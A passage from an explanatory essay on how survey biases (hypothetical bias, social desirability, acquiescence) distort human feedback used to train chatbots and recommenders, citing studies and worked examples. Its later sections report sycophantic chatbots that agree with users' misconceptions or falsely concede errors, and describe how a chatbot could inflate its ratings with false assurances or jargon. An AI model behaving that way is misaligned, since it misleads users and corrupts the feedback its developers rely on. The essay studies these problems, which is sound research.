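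Economists disagree about the causes. The simplest explanation is that people who won't have to pay have little reason to consult their budgets or think hard. Haghani and colleagues also describe strategic answers in the second part of their review. Someone who suspects that a company will use her answer to set a price may name less than she would pay, and an opponent of a new toll road may claim that she would take the slow route. Someone who wants a park funded by other people's donations may name more than she would pay. Strategy can push answers in either direction, and so can the shortcuts that tired respondents take. A wish to appear virtuous can add to the overstatement when the good has a moral side.

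Even a careful, honest respondent may be wrong. People have difficulty predicting how they will feel and act in a state they are not in, which psychologists call the "hot-cold empathy gap." A person at a desk may sincerely expect to enjoy riding in a self-driving car and then hate the first trip.

These explanations imply different remedies. Real consequences should help when a respondent knows her preference but has no reason to work it out or report it. They help less when she cannot foresee the experience, and trying the product first would then be better. Haghani and colleagues suggest surveying people straight after a ride in an autonomous vehicle and comparing their answers with a control group's.

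### Warnings, certainty and real stakes

Cheap talk is a short text, shown before respondents answer, that warns them about hypothetical bias, explains why people overstate, and asks them to choose as if the choice were real. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that the warning lowers stated values by about 20%. That would reduce a ratio of stated to real values from 1.35 to 1.08, but a ratio of 2.60 only to 2.08. The warning had a larger effect where the actual bias was larger. Results from single experiments have been less consistent. In an experiment on apples that had a real benchmark, the reduction was not statistically significant for most of the apples' features. In another experiment, the warning worked only on people who found the task easy.

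In certainty correction, the researcher asks respondents how sure they are after they answer, and counts an unsure "yes" as a "no". Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would buy a product, while 40 of 100 buy it in a group that has to pay. If the analyst counts only "yes" answers with a certainty of at least 8 out of 10, the 60 might fall to 42, and with a cut-off of 9 it might fall to 25. In *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, Penn and Hu (2023) found the method more effective than cheap talk. It can remove the bias completely, but it can also overcorrect. Without a paying group, the analyst has no firm basis for choosing the cut-off.

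The most direct remedy is to give the answer consequences, for instance by drawing one choice at random and carrying it out. Researchers tried this before the launch of a music streaming service, and choices made with something at stake predicted people's behaviour five months after the launch better than hypothetical choices did. For public projects, it may be enough that respondents believe their answers have a real chance of influencing the decision. When a product doesn't exist yet and so can't be delivered, researchers can instead use a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for candour. Respondents give their own answers and predict everyone else's, and an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The payment doesn't correct the answers of someone who sincerely misjudges what she would do.

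In the studies Atozou and colleagues collected, the median ratio was 1.08 with some remedy and 1.58 without one, and the means were 1.42 and 2.52. Other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Also, nearly half of the 56 tests that Haghani and colleagues reviewed had no realistic benchmark. The researchers in those tests counted a lower stated value as a success, so a warning that only made people cautious would have seemed to make them accurate.

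A remedy can lower the average exaggeration without correcting a ranking. If a warning lowers every answer by 20%, the documentary in the example falls from $14.00 to $11.20 and the comedy from $12.00 to $9.60, so the documentary still ranks first. To correct the order, the warning has to lower the more exaggerated answer by a larger percentage.

### Judging a reply to someone else's request

An annotator who compares two plans for a stranger's kitchen can misjudge them for two reasons. She won't have to cook there, so a bad plan has no consequences for her, and she didn't make the request, so she may not know what the person needed.

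People show a separate bias when they guess on behalf of others. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which people thought that others would enjoy products more than they would themselves, and would pay more both to get them and to avoid unpleasant things. If annotators exaggerate good and bad alike, this bias alone would make their answers more extreme without changing how they rank the options.

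The order of ratings also changes. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 people brought their own questions to a search service in which 25 others played the machine, then rated their conversations on a five-point scale. Groups of three outside annotators tried to rate each conversation as the user would. Their median rating matched the user's exactly in a third of conversations, and in 62% once the top two grades, which people found hard to tell apart, were merged. When a user had rated one of her conversations above another, the annotators put the two in the same order 71–77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the annotators' ratings.

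Discussion made the annotators agree with each other more but did not bring them closer to the users' preferences. Their agreement about whole conversations rose from −0.13 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their match with the users' order fell from 77% to 72%, even by the more favourable count. A developer who checked only whether annotators agreed would have missed this decline.

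In 29 of the 33 conversations where the two ratings were at least two grades apart, the user was less satisfied. Users most often complained that replies were too short to be useful, though a few found them too long. Others complained of slow answers or outdated information, which are easier to overlook for someone who doesn't need the answer.

Chu and colleagues used ratings of individual replies to predict which of two conversations a user had preferred. Their predictions were right about 65–70% of the time with annotators' ratings and about 87% of the time with the user's own. Some of that advantage probably comes from the same person applying the same standards to both the replies and the conversations.

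Other kinds of conversation give similar results. *Online vs Offline* (2024) found that outside ratings of empathetic chatbots did not reflect users' experience well and that the raters also agreed poorly with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators guessed which of two systems the user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option, and they agreed only 47% of the time.

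Even when raters agree with each other, their ratings may not reflect whether the work was done. *GAUGE* (2026) had three people rate 150 transcripts of AI agents working on users' tasks. They agreed well on how satisfying each transcript was, but their satisfaction ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. Ratings of clarity, respect and perceived helpfulness were also almost unrelated to completion, with no correlation stronger than 0.17. The raters never had to find out whether the task was done, as a customer eventually would.

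*PersonaCUABench* (2026) helps separate the effect of not knowing what a user needs from the effect of having nothing at stake. In its experiment, a language model played the user, with access to the full need behind the request. Its satisfaction ratings distinguished success from failure better than those of two human annotators who judged from outside. The simulated user had nothing at stake either, so its advantage more likely came from having that information.

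Giving a model more background isn't always enough for it to predict what people like, though. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict if researchers had liked parts of personalised reports. The models had the same papers and other context as the researchers, but they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Letting the consequences in

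The closest counterpart to a paying group would be feedback from people who have already acted on the advice. Since that takes time, *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens next and asking for a judgement after the outcome is shown. Its theoretical analysis finds that such hindsight generally reduces misalignment. One reason is that an immediate rating depends on the user's forecast of the outcome, which a chatbot can influence. If it wrongly assures a shopper that a camera is waterproof, she may rate the conversation highly until the camera gets wet. The method is only as good as the simulation, and would miss this error if the simulated camera never got wet.

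The simpler remedies carry over less well to annotation. Guidelines could warn annotators against overrating replies, but pairwise comparisons already cancel out a general tendency to overrate. The scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" is close to a certainty rating, so a developer could treat weak preferences as ties. This would discard some careless choices but keep any biased choices that annotators feel sure about.

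### Where the comparison with payment breaks down

Two chatbot replies usually cost the user the same, so choosing between them usually avoids one major source of hypothetical bias, which is forgetting one's budget. Even when money is involved, hypothetical questions do not always distort answers. In *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, Penn and Hu (2021) reviewed studies that asked how much people would want to be paid to give something up. Most of the studies found no bias, or less than is usual when people are asked how much they would pay. In Penn and Hu's own field experiment with honey, the hypothetical and real amounts did not differ significantly.

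A developer also can't correct reward scores by dividing them by the ratio of 1.35. Calling a value 35% too high makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as money, and Bradley-Terry scores have no true zero. The payment studies give reasons to expect uneven errors, but they don't estimate how large those errors are for chatbot replies.

The benchmark is also less reliable for recommenders. Murphy and colleagues assume that real payments reveal true values. Applying the same assumption to a recommender would mean taking what people watch as the measure of what they value, and counting every documentary they request but don't watch as an overstatement. Yet a viewer who asks for documentaries and watches comedies late at night may have described quite accurately what she wants from the service, in which case her request is closer to what she values than her behaviour is.

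## Social desirability, when an answer makes the respondent look good

According to Kaminska and Foulsham, social desirability bias occurs when a respondent gives an answer that is more socially acceptable than her true attitude or behaviour. A viewer who asks for documentaries but watches comedies may really want more documentaries, or she may just like being thought of as someone who does.

Psychologists distinguish two forms of social desirability bias. In impression management, the respondent knows the accurate answer but gives a more flattering one to an audience. For example, someone who remembers staying home on election day may tell an interviewer that she voted. In self-deception, the respondent believes the flattering answer. Someone who saves long articles and never opens them may sincerely call herself a keen reader. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus published a questionnaire in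 1991 that scores the two forms separately, though it is hard to tell from such questionnaires whether people are exaggerating their virtues or actually have them.

Answering in private should reduce impression management but not self-deception, because people who have deceived themselves believe their flattering answers and will give them either way.

*The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a study of surveys on racial attitudes, argues that the bias arises only when respondents strongly want approval, lack privacy and have a clear idea of which answer other people approve of. If any one of these conditions is missing, the other two should have little effect. Because of the last condition, the bias depends on the item being rated. One of two replies to a question about immigration may well seem the more respectable choice to an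 annotator, which is not the case with two recipes for lentil soup.

### Answers checked against records

Researchers can measure the bias directly when independent records show the true answers. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, surveyed recent university graduates about potentially sensitive matters and compared their answers with records. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web questionnaire. Different kinds of people may agree to take part in each version, so without the records, a difference in who answered could be mistaken for a difference in honesty.

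Graduates reported more sensitive information, and did so more accurately, on the web than to an interviewer, with the automated voice in between. According to Kaminska and Foulsham, other record checks consistently show errors in the same direction, with people underreporting abortions and drug use and overreporting voting.

Satisfaction ratings can't be checked against a record, but they also vary with whether the respondent is speaking to an interviewer. *Social desirability bias and mode effect*, published by ICMA, an association of local government managers, describes a Pew Research Center comparison in which the share of people satisfied with their family life was 18 percentage points higher by phone than on the web. The gap alone doesn't show which answers were right, but the record checks found web answers more accurate, so the phone answers are probably inflated. A company whose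 support staff phone customers for a score should expect higher scores than one that sends a form.

### Hiding the individual answer

Survey researchers can also ask a sensitive question without learning any one person's answer. In a list experiment, they randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many are true. The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I like it when a chatbot flatters me", and also reports only the total. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20% of people like the flattery.

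In randomised response, chance provides the cover. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If a share $\pi$ of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi$$

so 60% yes answers imply that $\pi$ is 20%. A single "yes" reveals little, since the coin may have dictated it.

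Both methods add noise. Suppose the true share is 20% and 1,000 people take part. If everyone answers honestly, a direct question gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/1000}$, or 1.3 percentage points. With randomised response, the share of yes answers has a standard error of 1.55 points, which doubles to 3.1 points when the analyst converts that share into an estimate of $\pi$. In the list experiment, if each harmless statement is true for half the people and the statements are unrelated, the counts have a variance of 1.00 in the group without the sensitive statement and 1.16 in the group with it. With 500 people in each group, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.16/500}$, or 6.6 points.

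| Method | Standard error with 1,000 people | People needed to match the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.3 points | 1,000 |
| Randomised response | 3.1 points | 6,000 |
| List experiment | 6.6 points | 27,000 |

A list experiment's extra noise is worth accepting only if the bias is large. To detect the bias, a researcher compares its estimate with the share of people who admit to the behaviour when asked directly. If 12% admit it and the list experiment gives 20%, the 8-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

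Respondents also have to follow the instructions, and someone who has never taken drugs may refuse to say "yes" just because a coin landed heads. For some sensitive behaviours, randomised response has done worse than a plain question. In one check against observed behaviour, a locked ballot box was much more accurate than randomised response. Researchers keep looking for simpler versions. A special issue edited by Jann, Krumpal and Wolter (2019), *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys*, includes a variant of the list experiment called the person count technique and a method that needs no coin.

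A list experiment could estimate how many users like flattery, but training a reward model requires a label for each pair of replies, which randomised response can provide. Suppose annotators use a private random draw to decide when to reverse their choice, and do so a quarter of the time. If 45% truly prefer reply A, the reported share will be 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 55%, or 47.5%. The developer knows the reversal rate and can recover the 45%, but needs about four times as many comparisons for the same precision. This would help only with impression management, because privacy doesn't change the answers of annotators who have deceived themselves.

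### Politeness to a machine that asks about itself

Most people rate a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks about it than when a colleague does. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested whether people do the same for computers. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with only ten people in each group. Nass and his collaborators later argued that people automatically treat computers as social beings, even when they have a lot of experience with them.

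Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both gave an average of 5.7. She suggests that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. She also points out that people now assume computers are connected, so both groups may have been polite. The averages fit that explanation, since both are close to the score students gave in 1994 when the computer they were rating asked the questions. This is weak evidence, because different students in another decade may simply have liked the lesson more. The 1994 difference may also have been partly luck, since each group had ten people.

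Both experiments deliberately avoided cues such as a chatbot calling itself "I" or apologising, so they are weak evidence about chatbots that do these things. Studies of more sociable machines suggest that people care less about impressing them than about impressing other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to please or defer to an interviewer when they believed it was human than when they believed it was a computer. *One size fits all?*, a study of social behaviour towards robots, found that participants were less considerate to robots than to humans. In an experiment with 1,684 people, *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) found that politeness faded faster over a session with an AI than with a human, although a human-like avatar slowed the decline.

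*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, classed the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of them and polite in 5.6%. This is only indirect evidence that users don't inflate ratings out of courtesy, since a curt user can still give a generous rating. A developer could test for courtesy by randomly varying whether the rating request comes from the chatbot in its own voice or from a plain form after the chat has closed. If ratings are higher when the chatbot asks, and the increase is larger for a warmer chatbot, training on those ratings would reward warmth for making criticism feel rude.

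### Raters with something to lose

Social desirability can bias annotators' labels as well as survey answers. Eckman and colleagues note that surveys usually ask people about themselves, while annotators mostly judge something else. But those judgements can also reveal something about the annotator. An annotator who thinks a borderline racist joke is harmless may still label it "harmful" because she worries about what her employer will think. If many annotators do this, the chatbot learns to refuse jokes that few of them privately mind.

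There is little evidence on social desirability in annotators' ratings. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) includes interviews with nine crowd workers about how their work practices and employment conditions can bias their labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that annotators who rated similar prompts more consistently also rated them as more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. The ratings were anonymous, so they can't be used to measure the effect of an audience. Consistency doesn't rule out social desirability either, because an annotator who always picks the safe label is perfectly consistent. A direct test would be to tell a random half of the annotators that a reviewer will see their names beside their ratings.

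The closest experiment is in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in each round. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group. The difference was roughly a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and two thirds in the second, judging from the reported test statistics. Players received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one round, so rejecting $3 could cost them 15 cents.

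People in the second experiment rejected unfair offers at about the same rate whether they expected to meet the trained AI themselves or were told that only others would. Self-interest therefore does not explain the shift. But the webcam icon that reminded participants of the training may also have made them feel watched, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Language models used as annotators also show social desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three open models, stresses that the resulting errors can run in different directions.

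On marketplaces where buyers and sellers rate each other, fear of retaliation also raises star ratings, though this is a different motive from a wish for approval. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. Since 2014, Airbnb has hidden each review until both sides have written one or the deadline has passed, which prevents direct retaliation. Hiding reviews doesn't make it easier to criticise a friendly host, however, so a friendly host may get better ratings than a distant one for the same room.

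### Asking users what they want to see

Many services ask new users to tick the topics that interest them. On a news service, some people who want celebrity news may be embarrassed to say so, and some with no interest in foreign affairs may feel they should be interested.

| | Celebrity news | Foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want it | 300 | 200 |
| Want it but leave the box empty | 100 | 0 |
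| Tick the box without wanting it | 0 | 150 |
| Boxes ticked | 200 | 350 |

The ranking system now treats foreign affairs as the more popular topic, and 43% of the people who ticked it will get news they don't want. If the system also predicts interests for people who skipped the form, it will repeat the error for them. Asking users to choose between the two topics would not cancel this bias, because it is tied to the topics themselves.

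Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what happens when a feed is based on what users say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. The engagement timeline was the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement such as replies, retweets and time spent. The chronological timeline was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the average difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

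| Outcome, as judged by the user | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility across party lines | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had shown that the engagement timeline kept people on the platform longer. Yet users barely preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline.

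Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement timeline, and users felt happier after reading it. It also contained less hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline. The two timelines did not differ significantly in how they made users feel about either side.

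Users asked for fewer tweets from their opponents, the opposite of what we would expect if they had wanted to look open-minded. A web survey about particular tweets may put little pressure on people to seem fair, or users may have disliked these tweets even more than they admitted. Their disapproval of angry tweets is harder to interpret because such disapproval is both common and respectable. The audit did not vary how private the answers were, so it can't separate sincere disapproval from a wish to look good.

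The result also depends on the tweets available. About half of each user's pool came from the engagement algorithm, which may have selected few polite tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

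An earlier Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a considered preference as well as a reflex. Another possible explanation is social desirability, since many people would be ashamed to say they prefer posts from their own race, but few are embarrassed to prefer their own party. If so, part of the Facebook result may reflect what people were willing to admit.

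### Error or aspiration

Suppose a Facebook user says she wants to see posts from people of other races as much as posts from people of her own race, but she mostly clicks on the latter. Whether her answer is a distortion depends on what the feed is supposed to serve.

Social desirability bias is arguably an error because it makes answers depend on who will hear them. If a respondent would give one answer to an interviewer and another on a private form the same afternoon, her values have not changed, so the difference comes from the interviewer's presence. A system trained on the answer she gave the interviewer will fill her feed with posts that suit the image she wanted to present, even though the interviewer will never see them.

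But her clicks, like the viewer's late-night comedies, may reflect habits she dislikes. People often want to appear unprejudiced because they believe prejudice is wrong, and the thought of having to defend a choice in public can help them act on that belief. On this view, her answer describes the preference she endorses on reflection, and a feed that follows her clicks makes it harder for her to act on it. The ultimatum game gives this view some support, because participants gave up money to teach the AI to be fair. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports that people who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even after learning that their choices would no longer train anything. However, Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, which could have continued after the participants' original reason for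 rejecting the offers was gone.

A useful first test is to ask the question privately, through a list experiment or an anonymous form. If the user's stated wish disappears, it was mostly meant to impress others. If it remains, she isn't saying it for an audience, but she may still be deceiving herself. A private setting that shows her more posts from other groups would help test this, with any change taking effect the next day so that a passing impulse can't undo it. If she keeps the setting on for a month and is glad of it, that suggests the wish was a real aspiration, even if she sometimes clicks on other things. If she turns it off and doesn't miss it, she probably had a mistakenly flattering view of herself when she first answered.

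The aspiration argument is much weaker for paid annotators. A user who asks for a better feed will be the one using it, and she is entitled to ask for one that suits the person she hopes to become. An annotator who marks a joke as harmful in order to look responsible is choosing for other people.

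## Acquiescence, and how it differs from rewarding agreement

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the question says. Unlike social desirability, it doesn't depend on which answer looks good. An acquiescent respondent would agree that a chatbot was helpful, and would also agree if the statement said it was unhelpful. The psychologist Douglas Jackson demonstrated this with a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes. He wrote a second version in which every statement meant the opposite, yet people who agreed most with one version also tended to agree most with the other.

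### Why people say yes

The simplest explanation for acquiescence is low effort. A satisficing respondent may look for a reason to agree and stop once she finds one, or she may say "yes" without considering the statement because agreeing is normal in conversation. Acquiescence may also come from politeness, since contradicting someone is mildly rude, or from deference to the researcher, who presumably had a reason for making the statement. Some people also seem more agreeable by temperament.

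The political scientists Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, correct an error in experiments they published in 2023 and confirm the main result. In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions about conspiracies, rumours and political facts. Each respondent saw either the original statement or its negation, chosen at random. Someone who rejects "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump" in effect affirms that he did, so without acquiescence, measured belief should be the same for both versions.

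| Claim | Endorsed it when the statement made the claim | Endorsed it when the statement denied the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Trump refused in the third debate to say whether he would concede | 53% | 32% |
| Candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

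The original wording produced more belief than the negated wording for 52 of the 53 questions. Some negations were not exact opposites, but the pattern also held for the 35 that clearly were. Paying respondents for correct answers did not remove the effect.

The size of the bias depends heavily on who answers. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated one of the American surveys on the original online platform and on a panel whose members have a better record of answering carefully. The gap between the two wordings, which was 14.7 percentage points in the original survey, was 11.7 points on the same platform and 4.9 on the better panel.

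Cruz and colleagues had become suspicious because people with postgraduate degrees seemed the most acquiescent, when decades of research had found the opposite. The survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, and the result appeared once this error was corrected. The link with education disappeared on the better panel, and they conclude that it came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. Excluding people who failed attention checks weakened the link on the original platform but did not remove it.

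This supports low effort as the main cause on the cheaper platform. Cruz and colleagues also considered whether well-informed people defer to researchers on details they only half remember, but acquiescence was unrelated to political knowledge. Any of the proposed causes could explain the remaining five points on the better panel. A company that buys ratings from an unfamiliar vendor therefore can't assume that a published acquiescence figure applies to its annotators.

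### Finding the yes-sayers

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users find a reply helpful and 40% find it unhelpful, and 20% of each group answers "yes" to any question regardless of their view. The company asks half its users "Was this helpful?" and the other half "Was this unhelpful?"

| Question | "Yes" from the 80% who consider it | "Yes" from the 20% who always agree | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
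| Was this helpful? | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Was this unhelpful? | 32% | 20% | 52% |

If everyone considered the question, the two totals would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, and the excess is the share of yes-sayers. With 1,000 people answering each version, the sum has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so an excess of 20 points is too large to be chance, though an excess of 3 could be. People who always say "no" would reduce the excess, as would people who find the reply neither helpful nor unhelpful.

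Yes-sayers never answer "no", so every "no" comes from someone who considered the question. In this example, 48% answer "no" when asked whether the reply was unhelpful, and 32% answer "no" when asked whether it was helpful. Dividing 48 by the sum of the two, 80, gives the correct share who found the reply helpful, 60%.

Hill and Roberts propose a simpler correction, which is to average the two versions after reversing the second. Here that gives (68 + 48)/2, or 58%. This is slightly too low because the method assumes that acquiescence shifts the two results equally in opposite directions, but here it adds 8 points to one and takes 12 from the other. In effect, averaging treats the yes-sayers as evenly split between the two opinions.

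Yes-saying also makes systems look more alike. If a second chatbot's reply is helpful to 50% of people, it will get 0.8 × 50% + 20%, or 60% "yes" answers. The real difference between the chatbots is 10 points, but the measured difference is only 8. The better chatbot still scores higher, but the company needs nearly 50% more answers to detect the difference with the same confidence.

### When yes-saying misleads a system

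The order of the scores can change if yes-saying varies by topic or user group. Suppose 60% of people with coding questions find the replies helpful and 10% always say "yes", while for health questions the figures are 55% and 30%. The coding replies get 64% "yes" answers and the health replies 68.5%. A company that uses these scores to decide what to improve will work on coding, although its health advice is worse. A ranking system that compares articles across topics would have the same problem.

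A reward model is less affected by this error, because training a chatbot involves comparing replies to the same prompt. The extra "yes" answers raise the scores of all replies to a health question, so they don't change which one scores highest. But if the reward is the predicted chance of a "yes", the differences between health replies shrink by 30% and those between coding replies by 10%. The penalty for drifting from the original model then limits improvements in health advice more than in coding.

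Acquiescence is a more serious problem if the reply itself affects how often people say "yes" automatically. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence in China than in the United States, perhaps because many of the questions were about American rumours that Chinese respondents had never heard of. If users also default to "yes" when they can't judge a reply, a chatbot could earn better ratings by writing in dense jargon. A developer could test for this item-linked bias by asking both questions about plain and technical versions of the same replies.

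### Balanced wording, forced choice and their costs

Asking half the users the reversed question makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 1,000 people split between the two versions, the corrected estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected 68%. Matching the original precision would take about 1,700 people. Some respondents will also misread "unhelpful", particularly on a phone. The correction applies to the average, so a developer can't use it to identify which "yes" labels in a training set were automatic.

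Forced choice removes the option of simply agreeing, as in "Was this reply helpful or unhelpful?" Cruz and colleagues recommend presenting both statements and asking which is more likely to be true. However, Hill and Roberts tested a multiple-choice format of this kind and found no evidence that it worked better than their correction.

Pairwise comparisons of chatbot replies are also forced choices. They take more work because someone has to read two replies, and they don't show whether both replies are bad. Annotators can still be careless, but if one always picks the first reply, random ordering turns her choices into noise that doesn't favour either reply.

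### Agreeing with the question and liking agreement

Acquiescence is easy to confuse with people's liking for chatbots that agree with them. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure her cold, which is false because viruses cause colds.

| | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | She says "yes" to "Was this helpful?" without weighing the reply | Reverse the question |
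| Preference for agreement | She rates a reply higher because it says she is right | Show the same reply to people with opposite views |
| Sycophancy | The chatbot tells her that antibiotics will work | Change the opinion in the prompt and see whether the answer changes |

Acquiescence makes a rater more likely to answer "yes" whether or not a reply corrects her, so by itself it doesn't reward flattery. A preference for agreement does, and it persists in pairwise comparisons because one reply can agree with her while the other does not. The model may learn sycophancy as a result.

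Annotators can reward agreement even when the opinion is not their own. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may find a supportive reply kinder to the user, or may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because the user and the annotator then have the same misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

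### Early evidence from annotators' choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chatbots also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

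To see whether human feedback could be the cause, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices with the others held constant. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same dataset.

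Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but even a small preference can matter after training. A reply that wins 56% of the time against an equally good one has an advantage of 0.24 on the Bradley-Terry scale. With the drift penalty of 0.1 from the earlier list example, the exact solution would multiply the odds of agreeing rather than correcting by about 11.

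Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts containing 266 misconceptions and gave crowd workers two replies to each, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that persuasively agreed. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They didn't hold these beliefs and could not look anything up, so when they chose the agreeing reply, it was probably often because they had missed the error. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had chosen the best from 4,096 drafts.

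The preference model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

Stronger optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts reduced two of the three forms measured. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training must also have contributed.

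### How people rate advice that takes their side

The crowd workers in the misconception experiment judged replies to other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead studied people who received the replies themselves, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of these, participants imagined being on the side of a dispute that a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take their side or not.

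| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the live chats, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described such chatbots as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

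Participants rated the reply higher when told that a human had written it, but this did not change how much the sycophancy affected their judgement. Neither did a warmer, more human-like style. Developers therefore can't expect to solve the problem by labelling the advice as AI-generated or making its tone more neutral.

A system trained on these ratings would learn to take the user's side. There is good reason to call that harmful in the imagined disputes, where an outside group had judged the participants' side to be wrong. The live chats are less clear, because nobody outside the conversation had established who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

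The experiments also compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition and found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The ratings therefore don't show how much users would mind a tactful reply that sympathised with them and explained the other person's view. All participants were in the United States.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update described earlier reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It added a reward signal from thumbs ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Meta has also trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions.

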